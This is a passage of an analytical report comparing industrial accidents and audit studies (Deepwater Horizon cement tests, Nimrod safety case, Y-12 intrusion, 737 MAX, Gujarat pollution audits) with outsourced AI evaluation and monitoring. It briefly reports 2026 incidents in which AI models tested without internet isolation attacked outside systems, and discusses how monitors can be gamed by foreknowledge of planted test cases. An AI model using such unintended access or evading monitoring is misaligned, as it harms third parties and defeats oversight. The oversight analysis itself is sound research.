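ValuJet also failed to ensure that SabreTech's shipping staff knew the airline had no authority to carry hazardous materials. The US National Transportation Safety Board thought SabreTech might have handled the generators properly if ValuJet had ensured that SabreTech's employees knew this and could recognise hazardous goods. Aerossurance's *ValuJet Flight 592* quotes this assessment and the board's finding that SabreTech's shipping department had no formal system for tracking such materials.

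The board's report, NTSB (1997), examined how both companies handled hazardous materials and how well ValuJet oversaw its contractors. It gave three probable causes. SabreTech had not properly prepared, packaged and identified the generators, ValuJet had not properly overseen its contract maintenance, and the Federal Aviation Administration had not required smoke detection and fire suppression in holds of that type. The board's chairman, Jim Hall, spoke of "failure up and down the line", so the crash cannot be blamed on the contract alone. An airline's own mechanics might also have signed for caps they had not fitted, but its own shipping clerk would probably have known what it could legally carry.

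### The cement tests at Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and killed eleven people on Transocean's rig, the Deepwater Horizon. Only a few of the 126 people aboard worked for BP. Halliburton had designed and pumped the cement at the bottom of the well, and the direct cause of the blowout was the cement's failure to keep oil and gas out. The fullest account of who knew what is the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling.

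Halliburton used cement with nitrogen bubbles, which is lighter than ordinary cement and less likely to crack weak rock. If the bubbles merge or escape before the cement sets, the cement may let gas through. To test for this, a laboratory lets a sample set and measures its density at the top and bottom. At Macondo both figures should have been 14.5 pounds per gallon. Halliburton ran four such tests.

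| Test in 2010 | Density at top | Density at bottom | Chief Counsel's judgement | Did BP get the result before the job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | 16.8 | 17.6 | Unstable | No |
| 17 February | 15.9 | 15.9 | Unstable | Yes |
| 13 April | 15.7 | 15.1 | Unstable | No |
| 18 April | 15.0 | 15.0 | Arguable | No |

Halliburton contends that its laboratory carried out the 13 April test improperly and that the 18 April sample passed. Chevron later ran nine stability tests on the same recipe for the commission, and all nine suggested the cement would be unstable.

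BP's engineers decided when to start pumping, so they needed these results. They had received one failed result, from 17 February, which Halliburton's cementing engineer attached to emails on 8 March and 1 April. The laboratory report contained no summary and no pass mark, so a reader had to know that 15.9 was too high. Nobody at BP seems to have noticed the failure. A BP representative later said, "I think we didn't appreciate the importance of the foam stability tests."

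On 17 April Halliburton sent BP two more laboratory reports, neither of which included the stability test of 13 April. Halliburton says it finished the last test a few hours before the cement job began, but the commission found no evidence that any Halliburton engineer looked at the result in time. BP received the result on 26 April, six days after the blowout.

BP's in-house cementing expert could have interpreted the test results, and had warned on 8 March that foamed cement would be hard to keep stable in a well containing oil-based drilling fluid. The Macondo team consulted the expert on other questions but never passed on the results or asked for a review of the recipe. When the expert saw the recipe after the accident, they immediately raised several concerns.

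BP also had good reason to distrust Halliburton's laboratory work. It had learned from a 2007 audit that Halliburton's laboratory reports were hard to evaluate and often incomplete. BP's engineers had complained that Halliburton's cementing engineer left tests too late, and had asked Halliburton to assign someone else. On the day of the blowout, they were still discussing how to manage the engineer in the meantime. Yet BP did not insist on the obvious check of having someone at BP read a passing test result before the cement was pumped.

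### The misread pressure test

After the cement had set, a negative pressure test gave BP another chance to discover that it was bad. In this test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well below that of the surrounding rock and waits. If the well is sealed, nothing flows in and the pressure stays at zero.

During a test on the Deepwater Horizon, pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew then repeated the test on a second pipe, the kill line, and read zero. Both pipes led into the same well, so the readings should have matched, but thick fluid may have clogged the kill line. According to BP witnesses, a Transocean supervisor attributed the high reading to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid above a rubber seal pressed down on the well below. Transocean disputes their account, and its employees most closely involved died in the accident. Every industry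 expert the National Commission's investigators consulted said no such effect exists. BP's two well site leaders, its senior representatives on the rig, accepted the explanation and treated the test as a success.

The people judging the test on the rig had the reading, but they did not know how likely the cement was to have failed. BP's engineers on shore knew that Halliburton had pumped an unusually small volume of cement at a slow rate, and that the job used fewer devices to centre the pipe in the hole than were needed according to Halliburton's model. They did not stress these risks to Transocean's crew or to BP's own well site leaders. The crew then replaced heavy drilling fluid with seawater, which left the cement as the only barrier inside the well holding back the oil and gas.

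The engineers on shore would probably have recognised what the reading meant, but the well site leaders never asked them for help, and no BP policy clearly required them to. Within a week of the blowout, one of the well site leaders set out the bladder theory in an email. BP's head of drilling in the Gulf, an engineer who had been visiting the rig during the test, replied almost entirely with question marks.

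The crew also lacked a written standard for passing the test. BP's managers thought Transocean's crew knew how to run the test and needed only brief instructions. The most detailed procedure came from an engineer at a third contractor, M-I SWACO, who specified how much fluid to pump but not which readings would count as a failure. Transocean later argued that its crew were tradesmen who could not have been expected to interpret complex results. On the night of the test, however, the well site leaders trusted the crew because of their experience.

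In 2014 a federal judge held BP 67% responsible for the accident, Transocean 30% and Halliburton 3%, according to AFP's *US judge finds BP 'grossly negligent' in 2010 oil spill* (2014).

### Failures inside one company, and what contracts add

The same investigations contain plenty of evidence that handovers also fail within companies, so the involvement of contractors in these accidents may have been coincidental. On Piper Alpha, Occidental's day shift failed to tell its night shift about the valve. BP's engineers did not warn BP's well site leaders. In July 2026, OpenAI's security staff repaired a service without knowing how another OpenAI team had seen it being used.

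The best example of lost information involves two crews that both worked for Transocean, so no contract separated them. In December 2009 one of the company's North Sea rigs had an accident very similar to the Macondo blowout, when a barrier failed after passing a negative pressure test. The crew closed the well in time, but nearly a tonne of drilling fluid had spilled into the sea. Transocean wrote up the lessons and warned that barriers could fail after testing. It sent its fullest account to North Sea staff on 14 April 2010, six days before Macondo. It had put an earlier notice on an online system that the Deepwater Horizon's crew could use, but never told them it was there.

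Contracts still seem to make this kind of failure more likely, partly by giving people a reason to keep quiet. A technician from another contractor, Weatherford, learned that BP would not use the extra centring devices and was worried enough to call a supervisor. The supervisor answered, "Third party, we do what the company man requests." Halliburton's cementing engineer said that, with so few of these devices, a further check on the cement would have been advisable, but did not recommend one and "was never asked". Employees also defer to their bosses, but these contractors regarded unrequested advice as outside their job, which is harder to correct than shyness.

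A contractor can also choose which results the client sees. BP's cementing expert could presumably have looked up a test done at a BP laboratory, but not one in Halliburton's files. Halliburton still withheld information and materials after the accident. When BP hired an independent laboratory to test the cement, Halliburton would not supply its proprietary additives, so the laboratory had to imitate the recipe with substitutes. Halliburton did supply materials for the commission's tests, but refused to let the commission's investigators interview witnesses about the earlier results.

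A contract does give the buyer an obvious point at which to demand proof, which colleagues may be less inclined to ask of each other. BP could have made a passing stability test a condition of starting the job. The National Commission's investigators thought drilling could not be done safely without specialist contractors. They considered BP responsible for making sure information reached the right people, because the operator was best placed to see how one decision affected another.

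These problems are documented less thoroughly in research than in accident reports. In 2016 the Norwegian researchers Vibeke Milch and Karin Laumann reviewed empirical studies of systems in which several organisations work together and a major accident is possible. They grouped the problems under economic pressure, disorganisation, dilution of competence, and differences between organisations. Most of what went wrong on Piper Alpha fits under disorganisation, while the loss of a buyer's expertise is closer to dilution of competence. The review concluded that the complexity of working across organisations can interfere with managing safety, which makes the mechanism more credible but does not show how often it causes accidents.

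In a follow-up study, Milch and Laumann (2018) interviewed 14 people on a petroleum installation. Long relationships between the companies, managers who spent time in the field, and worker involvement all seemed to help. This evidence is suggestive at best, since it comes from a few people's views of one installation.

Accident reports can't supply the missing rate either. In *The influence of interorganizational factors on offshore incidents*, Milch and Laumann observe that petroleum investigations typically concentrate on technical, human and organisational factors, so they may overlook problems between companies. The most famous accidents create the opposite bias, because nobody investigates the many times a contractor left a permit on a desk and no accident followed.

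### The AI tests that were not offline

The 2026 failures in Irregular's tests resemble all three accidents in some respects. The developers relied on a statement in the models' instructions that the models had no internet access, much as ValuJet's staff relied on the word "empty". Both descriptions were false, and studying the instructions more carefully would not have revealed the error.

Anthropic also had evidence of the open connection without knowing it, just as BP had the failed cement test result for six weeks before the blowout. Anthropic's transcripts had contained signs of internet access for months, and its staff found some on the first day they looked. Neither client had assigned anyone to look for that particular problem.

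Both companies had also removed other protections because they trusted one barrier. BP replaced the heavy drilling fluid with seawater and relied on the cement. Anthropic ran its models without the usual misuse filters and relied on the isolation of the test environment. Anthropic at least had a good reason for leaving the filters off, but their absence made it more important to check the isolation.

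The comparison with Piper Alpha is weaker. The valve crew knew the valve was missing, but Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew the connection was open. If so, a better handover would only have passed on the same mistaken belief. Irregular would have had to test the connection, just as somebody on Piper Alpha would have had to test the flange for leaks. But Irregular's chief executive later said the isolation controls had not been configured, and blamed time pressure. If an engineer knew that when the tests began, the case is much closer to Piper Alpha than Anthropic's account suggests. Neither company has said publicly whether any engineer knew.

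The faults also took very different lengths of time to become apparent. Condensate escaped from the flange soon after the night shift started the pump. An open internet connection does no damage until a model uses it to attack somebody, which happened in very few runs. Someone judging the set-up by its results could have watched thousands of runs finish normally and concluded that the isolation worked.

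## Divided responsibility for contracted assessment and monitoring

Sharing information between a contractor and its client does no good if everyone who receives it assumes somebody else is dealing with it. Britain's Ministry of Defence had its contractor's safety reports on the Nimrod aircraft but did not read them carefully. At the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, contractors and federal officials received a daily list of faulty security equipment while the repair backlog grew. Nimrod is the closest industrial parallel to outsourced AI evaluation, because the ministry paid a contractor to find hazards, while Y-12, where the government paid contractors to watch for intruders, is the closest to outsourced monitoring.

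### How an extra checker can weaken a check

Suppose a careful reviewer catches 90% of the serious errors in a safety assessment. Adding an equally careful, independent reviewer would cut the share of errors missed from 10% to 1%. But if each reviewer relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 60%, together they would miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. That is worse than one careful reviewer alone, though three relaxed reviewers would miss only about 6%.

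These numbers are invented, and real reviewers may well do worse, because the calculation assumes that reviewers miss things independently. Two people who believe a system is safe will tend to skip the same things. At worst, the second reviewer signs what the first wrote without checking it. This catches no errors, but the second signature gives the next person more reason to trust the document without reading it.

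Dividing the work also gives each party a partly true excuse if something goes wrong. The author can say that an independent adviser approved the work, the adviser can say that it only gave advice, and the customer can say that it relied on experts.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and reached a pipe heated to about 400 degrees, in a bay that had no fire suppression and was inaccessible to the crew. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, investigated for two years and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

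The manufacturers introduced the design flaws when they fitted the original hot pipe in about 1969, extended the system in about 1979, and added permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. In September 2002 new regulations required a safety case for military aircraft, which gave the ministry a good opportunity to find these flaws. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss (executive summary of the Review, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

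Three organisations worked on the safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases, in which it was supposed to identify and assess the hazards. The ministry's own Nimrod project team was responsible for managing the work and for the third phase, in which it dealt with the remaining risks. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

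BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning unresolved, and 30% "Unclassified". The hot-pipe hazard, numbered H73, was in both groups, so between 40% and just under 70% of the hazards had no final answer. For many of them, the company had written only a vague recommendation that somebody should do further work. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left Open or Unclassified.

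QinetiQ could have corrected that impression, but it had never clarified its role, and it sent someone who was poorly briefed to the critical meeting. It then signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project, did not check the reports properly and signed off too. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes the sign-off as taking place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The ministry's team later reviewed the outstanding risks itself and classed the hot-pipe fire as "Tolerable".

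Two of the three parties thought another had checked. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) says the ministry assumed it could relax once it had outsourced the safety case to the original manufacturers. QinetiQ accepted BAE Systems' word that the work was complete. BAE Systems, however, knew what it had left open. An honest contractor might have prompted the other two to ask more questions, so part of this failure was concealment.

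All three shared a belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. Extra reviewers add least when they share an assumption like this. The belief also affected what they looked for. The task became finding old documents to show that the aircraft was safe, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, written by a former specialist at Britain's safety regulator.

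The staff at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, might have disagreed with the safety case because they flew and repaired an aircraft with a history of fuel leaks. None of them helped draw it up, and very few knew it existed. When a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004, nobody went back to the safety case to check what this meant for the rest of the fleet.

### How much of the Nimrod failure was due to outsourcing

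Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry bring its safety cases in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. His criticism extended beyond Nimrod. He described consultants in back offices producing long documents about types of aircraft they had never seen, and auditors who checked the procedure for writing a safety case without asking whether the case was any good.

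Lord Cullen had heard similar criticism a few years earlier at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A senior railway inspector, citing personal experience, told him that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another former inspector complained that auditors checked paperwork when they should have been checking what happened in practice. These are expert opinions, not measurements, but they came from a different industry and before the Nimrod accident.

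The case against outsourcing is less clear because the ministry's own employees made the fatal classification, in the phase it had kept in-house. They were also badly overstretched. The Review's chapter on organisational causes, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, describes a target of cutting the logistics organisation's costs by 20% in about five years, while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the demand for aircraft. The leader of the Nimrod team felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed the tier of senior officers above him that had shared responsibility for airworthiness. His team might also have missed the pipe if it had written the whole safety case under that pressure.

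The ministry had also received an early warning from its own people. An internal review in 1998 found low staffing and declining experience in the Nimrod force, and called for very attentive management. Officials dismissed these concerns as emotive crew-room talk, even though no contract separated them from the reviewers.

Outsourcing probably made the neglect easier. Haddon-Cave said the ministry had "outsourced its thinking". A team too busy to think about fire risks could buy a thick document that appeared to deal with them, then get a second company to sign it. Without the contract, the same team would have had no safety case, which a superior might have noticed.

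Some responsibility for the safety case could still be assigned. Haddon-Cave named and criticised ten people, five from the ministry, three from BAE Systems and two from QinetiQ, but it took 14 deaths and a two-year inquiry to establish who should have done what. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologised unreservedly and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures. That admission was narrower than Haddon-Cave's finding that the company bore substantial responsibility for the failure of the safety case. According to *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a statement from that December, the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new structure of "duty holders", officers who answer personally for the safety of the aircraft in their charge.

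An AI evaluator's report can also leave questions open, as METR's reports on Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did. Unlike BAE Systems, METR stated the gaps openly, but someone at the developer still has to decide whether to release the model with those questions unanswered. A customer or official who hears only that METR tested the model may mistake the test for an approval.

### The intrusion at Y-12

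Early on 28 July 2012, three antiwar activists cut through three fences at the Y-12 nuclear site and reached the building that holds its highly enriched uranium. They defaced the building and beat on its wall with a hammer. *Security Snafu* (Liang, 2012) gives the age of one of them, a nun, as 82. The site planned to spend about $150 million on security that year and was reputed to be one of the most secure in the country. The main account of what went wrong is the U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012).

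The alarm system detected the intrusion, but almost everything after that went wrong. A government assessment two months earlier had found that the system was very likely to detect an intruder, and on the night of the intrusion the guards knew immediately that several alarms had gone off.

| Step | What happened | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Several alarms went off at the uranium building | Site contractor, for the equipment |
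| Check by fixed camera | The camera covering that spot had been out of service for about six months | Site contractor |
| Check by movable camera | An officer used one against policy; it picked up the intruders, but the officer did not notice them | Guard contractor |
| Check by eye | Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside | Guard contractor |
| First response | An officer arrived late, took a phone call in the car, and noticed the intruders only when they came over to surrender | Guard contractor |
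| Control of the scene | A supervisor arrived and secured it | Guard contractor |

False alarms may explain some of this behaviour. A senior official at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the federal agency in charge of the site, thought they had helped make the guards complacent. The Inspector General published no count of false alarms, so it is unclear how many a guard handled per shift. The site introduced measures to reduce them after the intrusion.

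The guards also assumed the hammering was maintenance workers, who they said often turned up at night without warning. Site officials disputed this, saying that the guards' employer helped approve such work. The Inspector General could not reconcile the two accounts. Either the guard company knew about night-time work and did not tell its officers, or the approval process was not working as the officials believed.

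### Two contractors and a distant overseer

The NNSA had divided security at Y-12 between two companies. B&W Y-12, which ran the site, was responsible for the cameras, alarms and other equipment. WSI Oak Ridge supplied and trained the guards under a separate contract with the government. The guards depended on the cameras, but B&W Y-12 decided when to repair them.

Y-12 ranked its cameras below "critical", so repairs did not have to start within the 24 hours that the Department of Energy required for critical equipment. Pantex, a similar site in Texas, ranked its cameras as critical. Routine tests at Y-12 checked only that a device was sending a signal. One device was sending a signal while another of its features was broken. If that feature had been working, the guards would probably have detected the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone. Neither the security staff nor the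 maintenance staff knew how long it had been broken.

When equipment failed, the usual workaround was to send an officer to look. This made repairs seem less urgent, although the officers worked for the other contractor. They said that nobody told them which equipment was out of order when they came on duty, so they often found out while trying to respond to an alarm.

An earlier inspection, in 2006, had found a similar but more basic gap. The site had installed 90 concrete barriers with openings for the guards' weapons, but the openings were too small for the weapons' sights. The guard contractor had a chance to send the correct dimensions before construction but did not.

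Federal officials knew about the backlog of repairs. But under the NNSA's system of "contractor assurance", in which contractors assess and report on their own performance, the officials believed they had no power to step in as long as a contractor had identified a fault and arranged a workaround. One official said the instructions were to judge whether the contractors got the mission done, not how they did it.

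Every quarter, the local federal office sent headquarters excellent reports on the contractors, which senior officials said were based on the contractors' assessments of themselves. Headquarters then gave the contractors high ratings based on those reports. The self-assessments looked more authoritative at each of the two levels of government they passed through, although neither level did much checking of its own. Both the site contractor and the federal officials also had the daily list of degraded equipment, but neither worked out what the faults together meant for a given part of the site.

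Money was a factor at Y-12, as it was with Nimrod. The site contractor had moved maintenance staff to an $85 million security upgrade without hiring more, so repairs fell behind. After the NNSA told the site to plan for a smaller budget, the guard contractor stopped nightly interior patrols and reduced roving ones. More funding might have got the camera repaired under the same two contracts.

Both companies were contractors, so the case cannot show whether federal employees would have guarded the site better. Splitting the work between two contracts looks more clearly harmful, and the NNSA evidently agreed, since it afterwards moved the guard contract under the site contractor. Oak Ridge Today (2012) reported that the government also gave B&W Y-12 a 30-day deadline to explain why it should keep its own contract. A similar split can exist inside one company, as it did between OpenAI's teams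 before the Hugging Face incident.

### Whether the guards' tests and training were real

A buyer of monitoring services needs a way to check whether the people doing the monitoring are competent. Tests and training records are the usual ways to check, but at Y-12 both were unreliable.

After the intrusion, federal inspectors planned to test a sample of guards. According to a follow-up report by the U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, on 29 August, the day before the test, an inspector found a copy of the test in the patrol vehicle of the WSI official escorting him, and the inspectors had to rewrite it. Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012) reported that many WSI employees, including captains and lieutenants, had received the test and its answers. Investigators found no evidence that the company had meant to cheat,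 though they doubted the credibility of contractors who testified that it had not.

In 2004 the Inspector General had already reported that two guards saw computer simulations of four test scenarios in advance. The Inspector General's office also heard of similar behaviour at Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s. In 2005 inspectors found that guards there had spent about 40% less time on combat refresher training than the plan required. Managers had reported the planned hours as completed, and some guards had signed attendance sheets for training they never received. Guards also routinely worked more than the 60 hours a week regarded as safe.

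Both in-house and contract staff sometimes sign for work they have not done. But a contractor has an extra reason to make the record look right, because its customer may use that record to decide whether to keep paying. The equivalent in AI monitoring would be a contractor that knew in advance which harmful conversations the developer would plant in its queue as a test. Its measured accuracy would be weak evidence of how well it performs in ordinary work.

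### Who watches AI models in use

AI companies use software for most of their monitoring because there is far too much material for people to read. This software has its own version of the false-alarm problem. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, ten of which are dangerous, and its detector catches nine of the ten while wrongly flagging one in a thousand harmless conversations. Reviewers will receive about 1,009 alerts a day, of which nine are real, so a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time. Reading all the alerts at five minutes each would take 84 hours, or more than ten eight-hour shifts.

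In August 2025 OpenAI said that a small trained team reviews conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others, and that this team can ban accounts. OpenAI may refer a case to the police if reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Its privacy terms for business customers have allowed both authorised employees and specialised outside contractors to read stored data when looking for abuse. So contractors can do some of this work, but the terms do not show how much they do or whether the small team includes any.

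Companies seem to do most of the monitoring of their internally used models themselves, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have their own monitors. None of the companies in the 2026 incidents has described hiring an outside firm to watch a deployed model around the clock, so the Y-12 arrangement may have no close equivalent in AI yet.

Better evidence about outsourced reviewers comes from related work, and it mostly concerns working conditions. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by content moderators, many of them employed by its contractors, that the job had harmed their mental health. TIME reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI through a contractor, Sama. The labels helped train a filter, so the workers were helping to build a monitor rather than watching live conversations. Low pay and distressing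 material would probably drive people out of such jobs, but neither case provides a turnover rate for AI monitoring.

The leading developers do not appear to publish how many reviewers they use, who employs those reviewers, how long they stay or how they train. They also do not report how often reviewers escalate a case or what happens next. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether contract reviewers are worse at this work than employees.

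Escalation can fail to prevent harm even when a case reaches the right people. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account for misuse connected with violence and considered telling the Canadian police, but decided that the case did not meet its threshold for a referral. In February 2026 the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Somebody had detected the danger and senior people had discussed it, so the deciding factor was where the company had set its threshold. Using in-house or agency reviewers would not have changed that threshold.

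### Who answers when an outside tester causes harm

If a model escapes from a contractor's test and damages a stranger's computers, the stranger's obvious legal claim is against the contractor. In England and most of the United States, a company that hires an independent contractor is not normally liable for the contractor's carelessness. The UK Supreme Court applied this rule to an outside assessor in 2020, when it held that Barclays was not liable for alleged assaults by a self-employed doctor it had paid to examine job applicants.

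Some exceptions might apply to an AI developer. A company can be liable for its own negligence in choosing or instructing a contractor, and it remains liable for some duties and some unusually dangerous activities even when it hires a contractor to carry them out. Someone harmed by a test might argue that the developer was careless in supplying a model with its misuse filters removed without making sure that the test environment was sealed. The developer would presumably reply that it had hired specialists to seal it. No court seems to have decided yet how this argument applies to an AI evaluation.

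A victim may also struggle to sue for negligence, because courts are often reluctant to allow claims for purely financial loss, and an intruder that copies some data may cause little else. Criminal law is also an awkward fit, because the model cannot be a defendant and the main British and American hacking offences require that a person meant to get into a system without permission. The engineers in the 2026 incidents reportedly believed that their models were offline.

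Contracts between the developer and the tester can shift the cost of compensation from one to the other, whoever was at fault. After Piper Alpha, the operator compensated the victims and their families, then sought the money back from the contractors that had employed the victims. The House of Lords held the contractors to clauses in which they had promised to cover injuries to their own staff, largely regardless of who had caused the accident. The judge who divided the blame for Deepwater Horizon was deciding how much each company had contributed to the disaster, which is a separate question from who must pay under a contract.

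Such clauses settle who pays, but they may make developers less careful. A developer has less financial reason to check the connections itself if its contractor has promised to cover every loss. The promise is also worth only what the contractor can pay, and a small testing firm could not cover a very large loss without insurance.

AI testing has no equivalent to the British rule that makes the operator of a nuclear site liable for nuclear damage to outsiders, even if a contractor's mistake caused it. Victims don't have to prove that anyone was negligent. The operator can still choose its contractors freely, but it can't tell victims to sue them instead.

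For the 2026 incidents, neither Irregular nor its four customers have published the contract terms on who would pay for damage, whether any cap applied, or what insurance Irregular carried. It is also not public whether the organisations the models broke into have been compensated. Anthropic promised to take responsibility for the repairs without saying who would pay for the damage.

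## Who pays the evaluator, and how long it stays

A developer's own evaluators depend on it for their salaries and careers, so they have a reason to go easy on its models. Outsiders have a similar reason if the developer chooses them, pays them or decides what they may see. The best evidence that this can change comes from polluting factories in India. The same audit firms reported much more honestly at factories where researchers had changed who chose the auditor, who paid and who checked the readings than at other factories.

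A new evaluator has no friends at the company to protect, but may not understand its systems. Research on financial auditing suggests that auditors do worst in their first few years with a client, so replacing AI evaluators often to keep them independent may reduce the quality of their work.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing employees to check on its behalf that aircraft designs meet FAA rules. Boeing pays these "authorized representatives", but they are supposed to represent the FAA's interests. Their work came under scrutiny after two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, published in September 2020.

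A whistleblower gave the committee the results of an internal survey from November 2016, when Boeing was busiest certifying the aircraft. More than 520 people took part. Of the representatives who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and four-fifths of those had experienced it more than once. In their comments, respondents mentioned workload, schedules and the confusion of being both the FAA's representative and Boeing's expert on the same subject. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that 97% understood how to report undue pressure, but about 29% worried about what would happen to them if they did.

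A survey like this measures how people felt, but not whether they let anything unsafe through. To find that out, the committee looked at what representatives knew about MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and a faulty reading triggered it in both crashes. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew that Boeing had this evidence, but the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA.

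In 2013 a representative agreed with a plan to avoid describing MCAS as a new function, because a new function might need more certification work and pilot training. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about how pilots would cope if MCAS activated repeatedly and how a faulty sensor would affect it. These problems were central to both crashes. Colleagues did not deal with the concerns properly, and the representative did not take them to the FAA. The committee acknowledged that not telling the FAA did not break its rules in every case.

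GE Aviation had the same problem as Boeing. The Senate Commerce Committee heard from a whistleblower there who had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing them to pass the same tests. An AI developer would put a team in much the same position by asking it to build a model's safeguards and then certify them.

Still, the 737 MAX complicates the case for handing all checking to outsiders. The person who saw the danger in 2016 worked for Boeing and knew the system well, and an outside inspector might never have thought to ask about it. FAA staff also faced pressure, even though Boeing did not pay them. Several career officials described FAA managers overruling the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff, 49% of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason employees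 don't report them.

### Auditors at 473 factories in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different arrangement.

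The price of existing audits gave good reason to suspect them. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment took place in two heavily polluted regions and covered all 473 factories there that were required to have an audit by a private firm. The researchers chose at random which factories would enter the new arrangement.

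| | Usual arrangement (240 factories) | New arrangement (233 factories) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool of money |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Re-checks | None that the auditors knew about | Unannounced, on a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

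Staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. They measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. Late in the second year, they also visited some factories under the usual arrangement, without warning the auditors, so that Duflo and colleagues could compare the two groups.

At the factories that chose their own auditors, 29% of readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. The most suspicious figures were for soot and dust from boilers. Auditors reported that 7% of these factories were over the limit, while re-checks found that 59% were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% of the re-check readings. Auditors seem to have made up figures that were low enough to pass and ordinary enough to avoid attention.

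Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more pollution at the factories that had not hired it, so better audit firms do not explain the drop. This is probably the most useful result for AI, because it suggests that a developer can't ensure independence by picking an evaluator with a good reputation.

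Factories under the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and limiting their influence reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

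The factories that cleaned up were mainly the dirtiest ones, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. This is probably because honest reports made a difference where they were likely to have expensive consequences. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's power and water less than 10% of the time when its inspectors found pollution just over the limit, but more than 70% of the time when they found more than ten times the limit.

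### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their experiment can't show which mattered most. They had only 473 factories, too few to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked them. If factories chose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business, even with occasional re-checks. And a randomly assigned auditor couldn't do a proper audit if the fee didn't cover its cost.

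Two results suggest that the reward for accuracy and the re-checks may each have improved reporting. Reported pollution at the reformed factories jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the reward began, and nothing similar happened at the other factories. Firms working under the usual arrangement also reported more accurately if re-checkers had recently visited one of their clients. Neither result comes from random assignment, so both are weaker than the main findings.

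A developer could not cite Gujarat as evidence that its results were honest if it paid its evaluators through a foundation but still chose them and let nobody repeat their tests. The same is true of a developer that only replaced its evaluators regularly. Gujarat already barred audit firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and false reporting was still widespread. A firm that had to leave one factory would still want the next one to hire it.

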